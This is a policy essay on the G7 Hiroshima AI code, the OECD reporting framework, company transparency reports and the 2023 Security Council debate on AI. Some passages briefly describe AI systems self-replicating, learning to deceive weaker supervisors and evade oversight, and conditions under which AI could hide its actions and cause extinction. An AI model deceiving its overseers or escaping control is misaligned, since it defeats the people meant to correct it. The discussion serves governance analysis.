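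The code comes closest to setting a red line in its introduction, which describes some AI systems as "not acceptable". These are systems that help terrorists or criminals, undermine democracy, do serious harm to people or communities, or create "substantial risks" to safety or rights. But the G7 did not explain what makes a risk substantial or who decides.

Companies went further a few months later at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), where they promised to define in advance the level of risk they would not accept and to explain what they would do if a model reached it. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Hiroshima code has no thresholds and no commitment as definite as this. But the Seoul pledge is also voluntary, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had signed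 it had not published the safety frameworks they promised.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer is testing a new model a month before release. The biologists on its red team find that the model gives enough help with making a biological weapon to get a non-expert past a step that would otherwise have stopped them.

The developer has so far done what the G7 wanted, because weapons are on the list of risks and Action 1 centers on testing before release. It should now document the finding and take "appropriate mitigation". It could train the model to refuse such requests, filter the answers, restrict access to vetted laboratories, or cancel the release. The G7 does not choose among these options. Its only standard for how much danger may remain is that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks".

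Releasing the model with no safeguards would clearly fall under the "not acceptable" sentence, since the model would facilitate terrorism. A release with safeguards that work most of the time is a harder case, and the developer would be judging its own product while competitors prepared theirs.

Publishing the weights would be even riskier, because other people could then remove the safeguards and the developer could not take the model back. Action 6 is meant to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release", so it does not cover a release that the company's own managers have approved. For such a release, a developer would have to rely on the general request to reduce risks and on the "not acceptable" sentence.

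Under Action 4, the developer should also share information on dangerous capabilities with other organisations and with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The G7 did not name an authority or set a deadline, and it is unclear whether a discovery in testing counts as an incident, since no harm has occurred yet. Some discretion is reasonable because a detailed public account might help people who would misuse the capability. A confidential report to a government would avoid that problem, but the code does not firmly require one.

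Action 3 of the code calls for a public report on safety tests with each significant release. If the developer cancels the release, no report is due, even though the model could still be on the company's servers, where employees might use it and spies might try to steal it.

Only the developer's own staff and any outside testers it hired are certain to know what its tests found. Everyone else depends on the developer's judgement. A careless rival that ran shallow tests would find nothing and publish a report with fewer problems, and readers would have little way to tell which company had tested more carefully.

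*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that "no institution can compel a frontier lab to modify, delay, or withdraw a deployment". It notes that SB 53, a Californian law, requires developers to report incidents but does not give the state authority over releases. The conclusion is about companies' voluntary commitments and fits the United States better than the EU, where the AI Act imposes legal obligations on the providers of the most advanced models. In either place, any power to intervene would come from national or European law, because the G7 has no such power.

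### Four questions for the code

| Question | Catastrophic risk | Human rights | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the G7 name the harm or need? | Yes, in up to five of the seven risks | Yes, in two of the seven risks and in Actions 8 and 11 | Partly, as climate, health and education |
| Did it give anyone a duty? | Requests to developers | Requests to developers, and a reminder to states of their legal duties | A request to "prioritize" |
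| Does anyone check? | Not under the code | Not under the code | Not under the code |
| Does anything follow from failure? | No | No, though existing law still applies | No |

The code is unusually specific about catastrophic risk for a diplomatic text of 2023. Three months after the White House commitments, seven governments and the EU agreed in writing that developers should check whether their systems could help with nuclear weapons or copy themselves. The code is weaker on what should happen after those checks.

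Rights take up more of the text. Bias, privacy and democratic values are among the risks in Action 1 and the research priorities in Action 8. Action 8 also mentions children and vulnerable groups, and Action 11 covers personal data. In the introduction, the G7 also points companies to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. But according to *The Gender Code* (2025), neither the principles nor the code mentions gender, and the code does not explicitly call for diverse development teams. Habuka and Socol de la Osa would add specific ways for people to obtain redress, for example when a biased system rejects their application.

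Sanchez-Graells objected instead that much of what Action 11 requests is already law in many places, and that the G7 put "Organizations should also comply with applicable legal frameworks" at the end, like an afterthought. A promise by G7 governments to enforce those laws would have helped the people concerned more than another request to companies. It would also have been within the governments' power, unlike much else in the code.

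The code is weakest on international development. Action 9 links AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and asks developers to work with community groups and support digital education. These requests are useful, but the G7 did not ask developers to help with the shortages that hold poorer countries back, such as a lack of computing power. Action 9 also asks developers to prioritise global challenges, but it is unclear over what. Sanchez-Graells doubted that most makers of generative AI could show that they follow Action 9, unless they argued that a general-purpose system is good for everything, and thought this "purely political aspiration" might have been better left out.

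### The argument over voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules usually argue first that they can be adopted quickly. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the July commitments a good first step that was faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action before writing them into law. Wang, Huang and colleagues add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary commitments also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, consider more than their legal exposure, and use one approach across several countries.

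Voluntary texts can also acquire legal effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list several ways this can happen: companies may write the code into contracts, courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for an accident, and governments may build it into their own rules. The last of these has happened. Japan put the Hiroshima principles into its guidelines for businesses, which are themselves voluntary, and the EU's legislators put much the same list of risks into the preamble of a binding law. These examples show that the code has influenced governments, but they are not evidence that a developer has tested a model more carefully because of it.

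Another advantage of voluntary commitments is that they do not automatically lapse when a government changes. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' voluntary commitments remained in place.

The first argument against a voluntary code is that a company faces no penalty if it declines to take part, signs up and does nothing, or does some of what it promised in a way that outsiders cannot verify. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge may give the illusion of action. This is worse than having no pledge if it makes a government think the problem is under control.

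A study of how well companies met the White House commitments is the best available evidence on how a text like the Hiroshima code works in practice. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had joined only in July 2024. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

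These scores measure disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company left its model weights unprotected. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the eleven companies largely do not develop models. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, since a company may already have been doing the same things. The study does establish that, more than a year after most companies signed, an outsider often could not tell whether they had kept their word. The same difficulty applies to the Hiroshima code, which carries over most of these commitments in similar or looser language.

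The code is also vague, and making it binding would not fix that. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are sympathetic to the code, write that its lack of specificity limits its practical use. Sanchez-Graells took the support of both the EU and Britain as a sign that the text leaves a lot of leeway. If governments do not fill in the details, industry may do so through its technical standards.

A voluntary code can be tied to binding law. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is also voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Companies that decline have the same legal obligations and must show compliance in some other way. This gives the EU much of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary rules want, and it gives companies a reason to take the code seriously.

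Much therefore depends on whether a voluntary code leads to law or takes its place. The White House and the G7 both presented their texts as temporary. Companies intended the July commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the G7 asked developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. The EU has since developed such an approach, but the G7 as a group has not. At the June 2026 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but no binding outcome emerged (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). In October the group's digital ministers discussed the safety of the most advanced AI, and the chair issued a statement that included a high-level expert group as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

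Until there is law, the most useful improvement would be a way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the kind of company making them, and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months after signing on what the company did to meet each one. The G7 recognized part of this need in 2023 when it promised monitoring tools, which led to a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025.

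## Company reports under the Hiroshima code

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024 and had to work out what the promised monitoring tools would be. At Trento in March, the G7 renewed its promise of these tools, and its working group on digital policy asked the OECD to design them. G7 leaders backed the plan at their summit in Apulia that June.

The OECD produced a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. Governments would have learned more from audits, but the G7 has no auditors, and companies that had only volunteered to follow the code could have refused to be audited.

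### The pilot and the final form

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit other companies' AI. None came from Italy, which was running the process, or from France.

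The pilot version of the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* reprinted passages of the code with questions for companies underneath. The section on Action 1 listed all seven of the G7's risks, including models that copy themselves and help with nuclear weapons, and companies had to explain how they identified those risks. Officials also asked companies how their red-teaming worked, what outside testers did and where their numerical tests fell short.

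After the pilot, the G7 wanted a more streamlined form that overlapped less with other reporting schemes. The final version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, went online on 7 February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, which range from identifying risks to supporting the Sustainable Development Goals. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, though Microsoft's 60-page report probably took longer.

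The list of seven risks was cut during editing. Companies instead had to describe how they classify risks in general, and could choose which ones to mention.

Industry helped to write the questions on the reporting form. Business at OECD, the lobby group that represents companies at the OECD, wrote in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) that "leading AI developers" had informed the OECD's work. The fullest independent study of the scheme is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), a joint effort of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research groups. It found that 17 organisations had sat on the task force behind the form and that fewer than half of them had filed a report. That is a poor rate for organisations that shaped the questions, though some may not have been AI companies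 with anything to report.

### Who has reported

Sources give different totals for the first round because organisations kept filing throughout 2025. The dates on the OECD's public list of reports explain most of the differences. The list had 19 reports by 23 April 2025, which the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. CAIDP's count of 17 on 22 April matches the number dated before that day. A twentieth report, from the Canadian firm TELUS Digital, followed in May. Four more arrived in October and November, including Amazon's, and the Indian company Infosys filed the 25th on 29 December. According to the OECD's web page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the analysis published in September 2025 covered all 25 reports, which cannot be right because five of them were filed later.

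Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in April 2025. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, and they still had no reports on the list by late November 2026. Chinese developers could not take part because, as Bogen and colleagues explain, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD AI Principles, and China does not qualify. These gaps matter because Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies have published model weights for anyone to download.

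Of the first 24 organisations to report, nine were Japanese, seven were American and none were British, French or Italian. Telecoms operators, a few consultancies with fewer than ten employees and a South Korean school filed reports, as did the makers of the most capable models.

### What the OECD found

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which gives "preliminary insights" from the first 20 reports. Larger technology companies had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and told their clients about them in contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Many organisations attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and some used AI tools to study how their models behaved. Watermarks and similar ways of marking AI content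 were rare outside a few big firms.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noted that companies stressed EU legislation as a basis for how they govern AI. Companies were thus at least partly reporting, under a voluntary scheme, what a binding law had already led them to do, although voluntary codes are supposed to prepare the way for law.

The analysis depends on the accuracy of reports that companies wrote about themselves. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions, and that permission to use the scheme's logo does not certify compliance with the code. The 20 organisations also volunteered, and companies with careless practices had good reason not to take part. The OECD nonetheless announced the study by saying that leading developers are "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", when its staff had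 evidence only that developers said they were taking such steps.

### One risk, from the code to a company's answer

Self-replication is the item on the code's list closest to a loss of human control. In the pilot form, developers would have had to explain how they identify this risk. The closest question in the final form is the first one, on how an organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks".

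Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers that question in one sentence, which refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's website. There, Anthropic describes capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research such as AI development. It also lists "autonomous capabilities" among the other things it studies, but the section does not mention self-replication. To find out whether Anthropic tests its models for self-replication, a reader would have to consult the company's safety policies and the long document it publishes with each new model.

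Anthropic also labels the sections of this web page with the voluntary commitments they relate to. It labels "Risk Identification" only with the pledge that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, not with the Hiroshima code. Anthropic last updated the page in July 2026. The page now describes a framework from December 2025 and a policy revision from February 2026, so a reader who follows the reference in the 2025 report finds material that did not exist when Anthropic filed that report.

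Most of the other answers work in the same way. The exceptions are short, such as a description of staff training and a mention of an agreement with other developers to share information about threats. When asked whether it prioritises projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, Anthropic referred to its public-benefit work and its efforts to align its models with human values. The alignment work does not address the question, but nobody at the OECD was responsible for returning the answer for revision.

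OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long and much more direct. OpenAI says it tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks and "model autonomy". It requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model it rates "High" and before further developing one it rates "Critical". The form includes a question on the security of model weights, the subject on which companies had disclosed least under the White House commitments. OpenAI replied that only staff whose roles require it have access, that it has a dedicated team for insider threats, and that outside auditors examine its security at least once a year.

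Readers still learn little from either report about the danger of any particular model. OpenAI mostly summarised its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) and the documents it had published with earlier models, and did not give test results. Readers get a dated summary in one place, with answers to the same questions that Google and Microsoft faced. This is excusable, because a developer that already publishes a long document about each model gains nothing by copying it into a form, and readers who want detail are better off with the original. The reports probably tell outsiders more about smaller organisations, which had less public documentation to refer to and, as Bogen and colleagues found, tended to answer more directly.

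### Criticisms and replies

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the form's designers and users. Their main complaint is that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not separate current practices from plans.

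The OECD was partly at fault, because in many of its questions it asked only whether an organisation did something, and a company can answer that truthfully without revealing much. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm only that they had policies. The reports were also hard to compare, because 13 organisations described the whole company, one wrote mainly about specific models, and ten did some of both. Bogen and colleagues list reports from 9 to 60 pages long.

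They also noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny, which were best able to answer in detail, gave some of the least detailed answers and relied on their own published documents. It is unclear whether these companies were controlling what outsiders see or had simply written everything down elsewhere.

Some supporters reply that the scheme could change companies' habits. Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, argued in the OECD's announcement that voluntary reporting spreads good practice and gives companies common reference points, which should help smaller firms to adopt AI. Microsoft's Amanda Craig thought the scheme could streamline reporting and help companies converge on what they should disclose. This is plausible, but a single round of reports could not show whether it happens.

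Several participants also told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. If so, the scheme may do some good even if the reports go unread. But the evidence again comes from companies that volunteered and are describing themselves, and none of it shows that a company tested a model more rigorously or delayed a release.

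The remaining defence of the scheme is that a stricter one would have fewer participants, which is probably true. According to Bogen and colleagues, participating companies had objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. The researchers asked for minimum expectations, examples of good answers and a clear note of which parts an outsider had audited, rather than scores. They also suggested that governments could take good reports into account when buying AI systems. Governments could do this without changing the code, and it would create the first real disadvantage to not taking part.

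### Version 2.0

The OECD revised the form after a pilot with organisations from seven countries and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. OECD (2026) presents the new version mainly as a way to bring in small and medium-sized firms, which the first version often suited poorly. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications on other companies' models, or use finished systems, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role. Tick-box lists have replaced many of the open questions.

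The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* covers weapons again. Companies can tick a box to show that they have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy". Those that do must explain when they would consider a severe risk "unreasonable", a word the G7 used in the code without defining it. A company without thresholds may describe its general policies instead. Another question covers who has the authority to release a model and what evidence they need. A developer that found that its model could help bioterrorists would have to settle these points, so the new form is a clear improvement on the 2025 one, provided that companies give real answers and do not refer readers elsewhere again.

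The OECD also added questions on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It asks how companies look for the risks of agents that plan and use tools, and how they monitor agents that interact with one another. The human rights boxes cover impact assessments and checks on risks to vulnerable groups. A development box covers testing in under-represented languages, and the OECD took this box from a commitment made at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

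The section on copyright is less impressive. One safeguard a company can tick is that its training makes "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data. Developers use this argument to defend training on protected works, and it does not protect authors.

More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, SoftBank and many smaller French companies. Fewer than half of them had a report on the OECD's list by late November 2026. The list then held 35 reports for the second round, of which 31 appeared together on 2 October. Anthropic had filed again without having pledged. Mistral had still not reported, and neither Amazon nor SoftBank had updated its 2025 report. About two thirds of the organisations that reported in the first round reported again in the second.

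French organisations filed ten of the 35 reports, after filing none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in 2025. Organisations seem to take part largely when their own government encourages them to, which would also help explain why there is still no British or Italian report.

The OECD told prospective participants that it planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. By the end of November it had published the reports but apparently not the analysis.

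### The Friends Group

Countries outside the G7 can endorse the process by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024. Member governments support the spirit of the process but take on no obligations by joining. By March 2026 the group had 66 member countries and regions. A parallel Partners Community of companies and international organisations had grown from 16 members at its start in February 2025 to 38.

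The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 34 members attended and nine countries sent ministers, including Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Indonesia and Peru. Japan was the only G7 country to send one. This suggests that the group matters more to Japan's diplomacy in Asia than to the rest of the G7. The group also gives poorer countries some access to a process that had excluded them, though not a vote on the code.

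At the meeting the members agreed on a voluntary action plan for the following year. It includes workshops on the reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan and Thailand, and a study of how the Hiroshima code fits with other rules, including the guidelines of Southeast Asian countries (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The World Bank and Japan are to run an "AI Academy" to help members develop skills and infrastructure. The UN Development Programme expects to support 14 governments in expanding African infrastructure, partly by giving them access to computing power, which is closer to what poorer countries lack than anything in the code.

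Several entries only describe what the organisation was already doing. Anthropic, for example, listed its website and the report it files with the OECD. Only one entry is plainly about catastrophic risk. It describes a workshop by the European non-profit SaferAI on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems.

### The G7 in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, the G7 leaders had moved on to other aspects of AI. Their statement at Kananaskis in Canada, *AI for Prosperity*, was mostly about helping governments and small firms use the technology.

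The G7 digital ministers continued the Hiroshima process at their Paris meeting in May 2026. They welcomed version 2.0, and France agreed to begin talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*. Microsoft had similarly argued that nobody can judge progress properly while every organisation measures it differently, IT Brief Australia reports. The ministers also agreed on work to protect children online, a tool to help small firms prepare for AI, and a "Vision on AI Openness" that supports access to models with open weights. Openness helps countries and companies that cannot afford to train their own models, but makes AI somewhat less safe.

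Catastrophic risk returned to the G7 leaders' agenda at their summit in Evian, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software. Security experts feared that attackers could use the model against the systems it was meant to protect, and the code lists this kind of attack as its second risk. A week before the summit, President Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security.

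The other leaders' banks and government agencies might now have to defend themselves without the best available tools. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use the restricted models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In their joint statement they also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

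The episode tested how much the Hiroshima process mattered when a model on the market frightened governments. The code had asked developers to consider whether their systems could help attackers, and Anthropic had twice committed to report on such matters, but the American president decided who could use the model. Any government can join the Friends Group by expressing support, but under the scheme a member could still be excluded from the trusted partners. The poorest members, which have the fewest people to defend their hospitals and power grids, would have the weakest claim to be let in.

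## The Security Council debate of 18 July 2023

No developing country took part in writing the G7's code. In July 2023, while officials were still drafting it, four G7 members (Britain, France, Japan and the United States) discussed AI in the Security Council with China and Russia, which are also permanent members, and with Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, which held elected seats that year. Three briefers spoke, all fifteen members replied, and the meeting lasted a little over two hours. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the verbatim record, contains every speech, some in UN translation.

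### Why Britain called the meeting

Britain presided over the Council that month and chose the subject. Its ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told reporters on 3 July that no country could manage AI alone. Asked to elaborate, she mentioned unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. She also thought AI could help close the gap between developed and developing countries. Her deputy, James Kariuki, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that he hoped for "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI".

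Britain was also promoting its own role. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the AI safety summit that later took place at Bletchley. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast by the independent group Security Council Report, said the debate appeared to be part of a wider British campaign to draw attention to AI. On the day of the debate, the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* publicised the summit, a £100 million taskforce on foundation models and the size of the British AI industry. The security concern may still have been sincere. Britain wanted to host the first global summit on AI safety, so it needed other governments to see AI as a danger, and the Council was a prominent place to make that case.

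At the beginning of July, Britain expected the outside experts to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Two weeks later it instead announced Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng was the only speaker to say outright that AI might cause human extinction.

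Britain's meeting was the Council's first formal one about AI alone. The Council had already held meetings on cybersecurity, peacekeeping technology and technology in general. China, Kenya and Mexico had organised an informal meeting on emerging technologies in 2021, and China's ambassador told the Council that AI first came to its attention then.

To guide the speakers, Britain circulated a short paper, the UN Security Council's *Concept note for the Security Council briefing* (2023). The note first listed ways AI could help the UN, such as monitoring ceasefires in real time, making mine clearance more accurate, forecasting where people will flee, and letting mediators consult large groups in their own languages. It then reported leading experts' warnings that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. It used the phrase "AI frontier risks" for the nearer dangers of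 biological misuse, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Disinformation got the most space, and the note cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that it severely affected their missions and threatened their safety.

Britain ended the note with three questions for members:

1. How can they promote safe and responsible AI while seizing its opportunities for sustainable development?
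2. How can the UN use AI in its peace and security work, and what protections might peacekeepers need?
3. How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI worsens conflicts and instability?

A member could answer all three questions without mentioning the danger to humanity that Britain had raised a page earlier. Britain also did not ask which uses of AI would amount to a threat to peace, though identifying such a threat is the first step towards any binding decision. Security Council Report had expected the meeting to produce no resolution or other outcome, so it can be judged only by its speeches.

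### Guterres on present harms and future generations

Guterres spoke first and began with harms already occurring. He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, and that criminals and terrorists faced low technical and financial barriers to using the same tools. He cited social media as a precedent, since it was built to connect people but now helped undermine elections and incite violence.

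Guterres then turned to "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He did not explain how such a disaster might happen, but cited a warning from the makers of generative AI themselves. He said governments that failed to act would be "derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations".

Guterres grounded this duty in the UN Charter, whose emphasis on protecting "succeeding generations" he took as a clear mandate to bring everyone together against long-term global risks. This stretches the text a little, because the preamble promises to save succeeding generations "from the scourge of war", and the founders were thinking of armies. The extension is reasonable if the harm would be as bad as a war, and Guterres claimed only a mandate to convene people, for which he hardly needed the preamble. The preamble would be a much weaker basis for telling a government or a company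 to stop building something.

Guterres gave three reasons why AI is hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public. Unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, AI tools can cross borders and leave very little trace. Companies also lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

Most of his requests, however, concerned states' own use of AI. He wanted talks on rules for military AI, a global framework for AI in counter-terrorism, and a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. He urged agreement that human control over nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn". He also asked each state for a national strategy on responsible AI, which could cover companies. He welcomed calls for a new UN body and announced the Advisory Body as a first step. He therefore offered the least specific remedy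 for the risks he described in the gravest terms, which were the ones the developers had warned about.

### Clark's case for testing

Clark, a co-founder of an AI company, told the Council that governments could not leave AI development "solely to private-sector actors". To show how quickly AI was advancing, he said that a decade earlier DeepMind had taught a program to play Pong and Space Invaders. The same techniques, he said, now produced systems that beat military pilots in simulated combat and stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors. He said companies had the computers, data and money to build such systems, so they would probably continue to decide how AI developed.

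Clark saw two dangers in AI. The first was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. The second was unpredictability, because developers were building "engines without understanding the science of combustion". Users find purposes for a system that its developers never foresaw, and it may show faults in use that nobody noticed in the laboratory.

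He then asked his listeners to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Employers test people before trusting them with jobs in the emergency services or the military, and he argued that AI should be tested too. No standards or even best practices existed for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, governments struggled to write rules that would hold developers to account, and companies knew more than the officials meant to regulate them. Clark concluded that sensible regulation has to begin with the ability to evaluate a system, and that approaches that start from "grand policy ideas" without measurement will fail.

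Clark was right about the gap in knowledge, and the reports that companies filed under the Hiroshima code two years later did little to close it. But his remedy has limits. Tests before release will miss any faults that appear only afterward, which was the second danger he described. He also did not say what a government should do when a system fails a test, and a regulator that can measure a danger but cannot stop a release is of limited use. Some sensible rules also don't have to wait for measurement. Governments could agree to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as Guterres had just asked, without evaluating any models.

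Clark did not mention extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call published that May to make mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Clark did not explain the omission, but in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), his own publication of the speech, he gave equal weight to safety and to the political power that AI brings to companies. He thought that a society that solved the safety problem but ignored corporate power could become so unstable that the solution "may not mean much", and added that some people would find this view controversial.

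### Zeng's case that AI could cause extinction

Zeng said he was giving his personal view, and he spent much of his speech on peaceful uses of AI. Most of the AI projects for the Sustainable Development Goals that he had studied were about health care and education, and very few dealt with biodiversity, climate or peace. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think" or "I suggest", saying that there is no "I" in the model and that AI should never pretend to be human.

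He wanted human control of weapons to be "adequate, effective and responsible", and warned against cognitive overload. A soldier who must approve targets faster than anyone could check them has only nominal control.

Zeng, who had also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, then told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction", and gave a separate reason for each.

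His near-term argument is that current AI processes information without understanding it but might still exploit human weaknesses, and nobody has found a way to protect people against that. It would not even know what humans, life and death are, and presumably nothing in it would make it hold back.

This is a decent argument that AI might do great harm without anyone intending it, but it falls well short of showing that AI could cause human extinction, because Zeng did not say how a system that manipulates people would end up killing all of them. Other parts of his speech suggest a route. He opposed using AI in negotiations between countries because it could amplify deception and distrust and create "bigger or even catastrophic risks", and he wanted humans always to make the final decision on nuclear weapons. An AI that deepened mistrust between two nuclear powers could plausibly contribute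 to a war. The lack of a known safeguard shows that this is possible, but is little evidence of how likely it is.

Killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, described his team's attempt to work out how AI could cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, and examined three possible means.

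- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out.
- A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
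- Ordinary climate change would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would be, if an AI could arrange their production and evade international monitoring.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. Zeng's near-term danger, the exploitation of human weaknesses, corresponds to the third. The systems of 2023 lacked the other three, and a system that does not understand death could hardly have the objective of causing extinction. Vermeer also thought that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Zeng's near-term claim is therefore a convincing warning about catastrophe but a weak one about extinction.

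Zeng's long-term argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. He said that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades. This argument is stronger because it does not require the AI to be hostile. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by using their land for other things, and a very capable system pursuing some other goal might treat people the same way. If so, Vermeer's first condition is too strict. Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, and considered only three means, so their work does not rule this out.

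The long-term argument also assumes that someone will build superintelligence and that people will be unable to control it. Zeng did not have time to defend these assumptions in New York. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later took up the second. Developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers, a method that will stop working when models are much smarter than the raters. Weaker AI systems could help supervise stronger ones, but the stronger ones might learn to deceive them. Zeng and his colleagues therefore propose combining outside oversight with an attempt to build AI that has a sense of self and empathy for others. They concede that a system that understands other minds well could also use that understanding to deceive people and evade oversight, so their proposal might increase the danger of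 AI exploiting human weaknesses, which Zeng had described to the Council.

Zeng gave no figure for the size of the risk, and there is no agreed one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that human estimates vary widely and gives estimates from 241 language models. Almost all the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Their answers are weak evidence about the future, because language models learn from what people have written.

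### What each member said

The table summarises the fifteen speeches in the order members gave them. An entry under catastrophic risk means the member spoke of weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help, or of AI beyond human control. A dash means the member said nothing of substance on the subject. "The Goals" are the Sustainable Development Goals.

| Member | Catastrophic risk | Military use | Rights | Development | Remedy proposed |
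|---|---|---|---|---|---|
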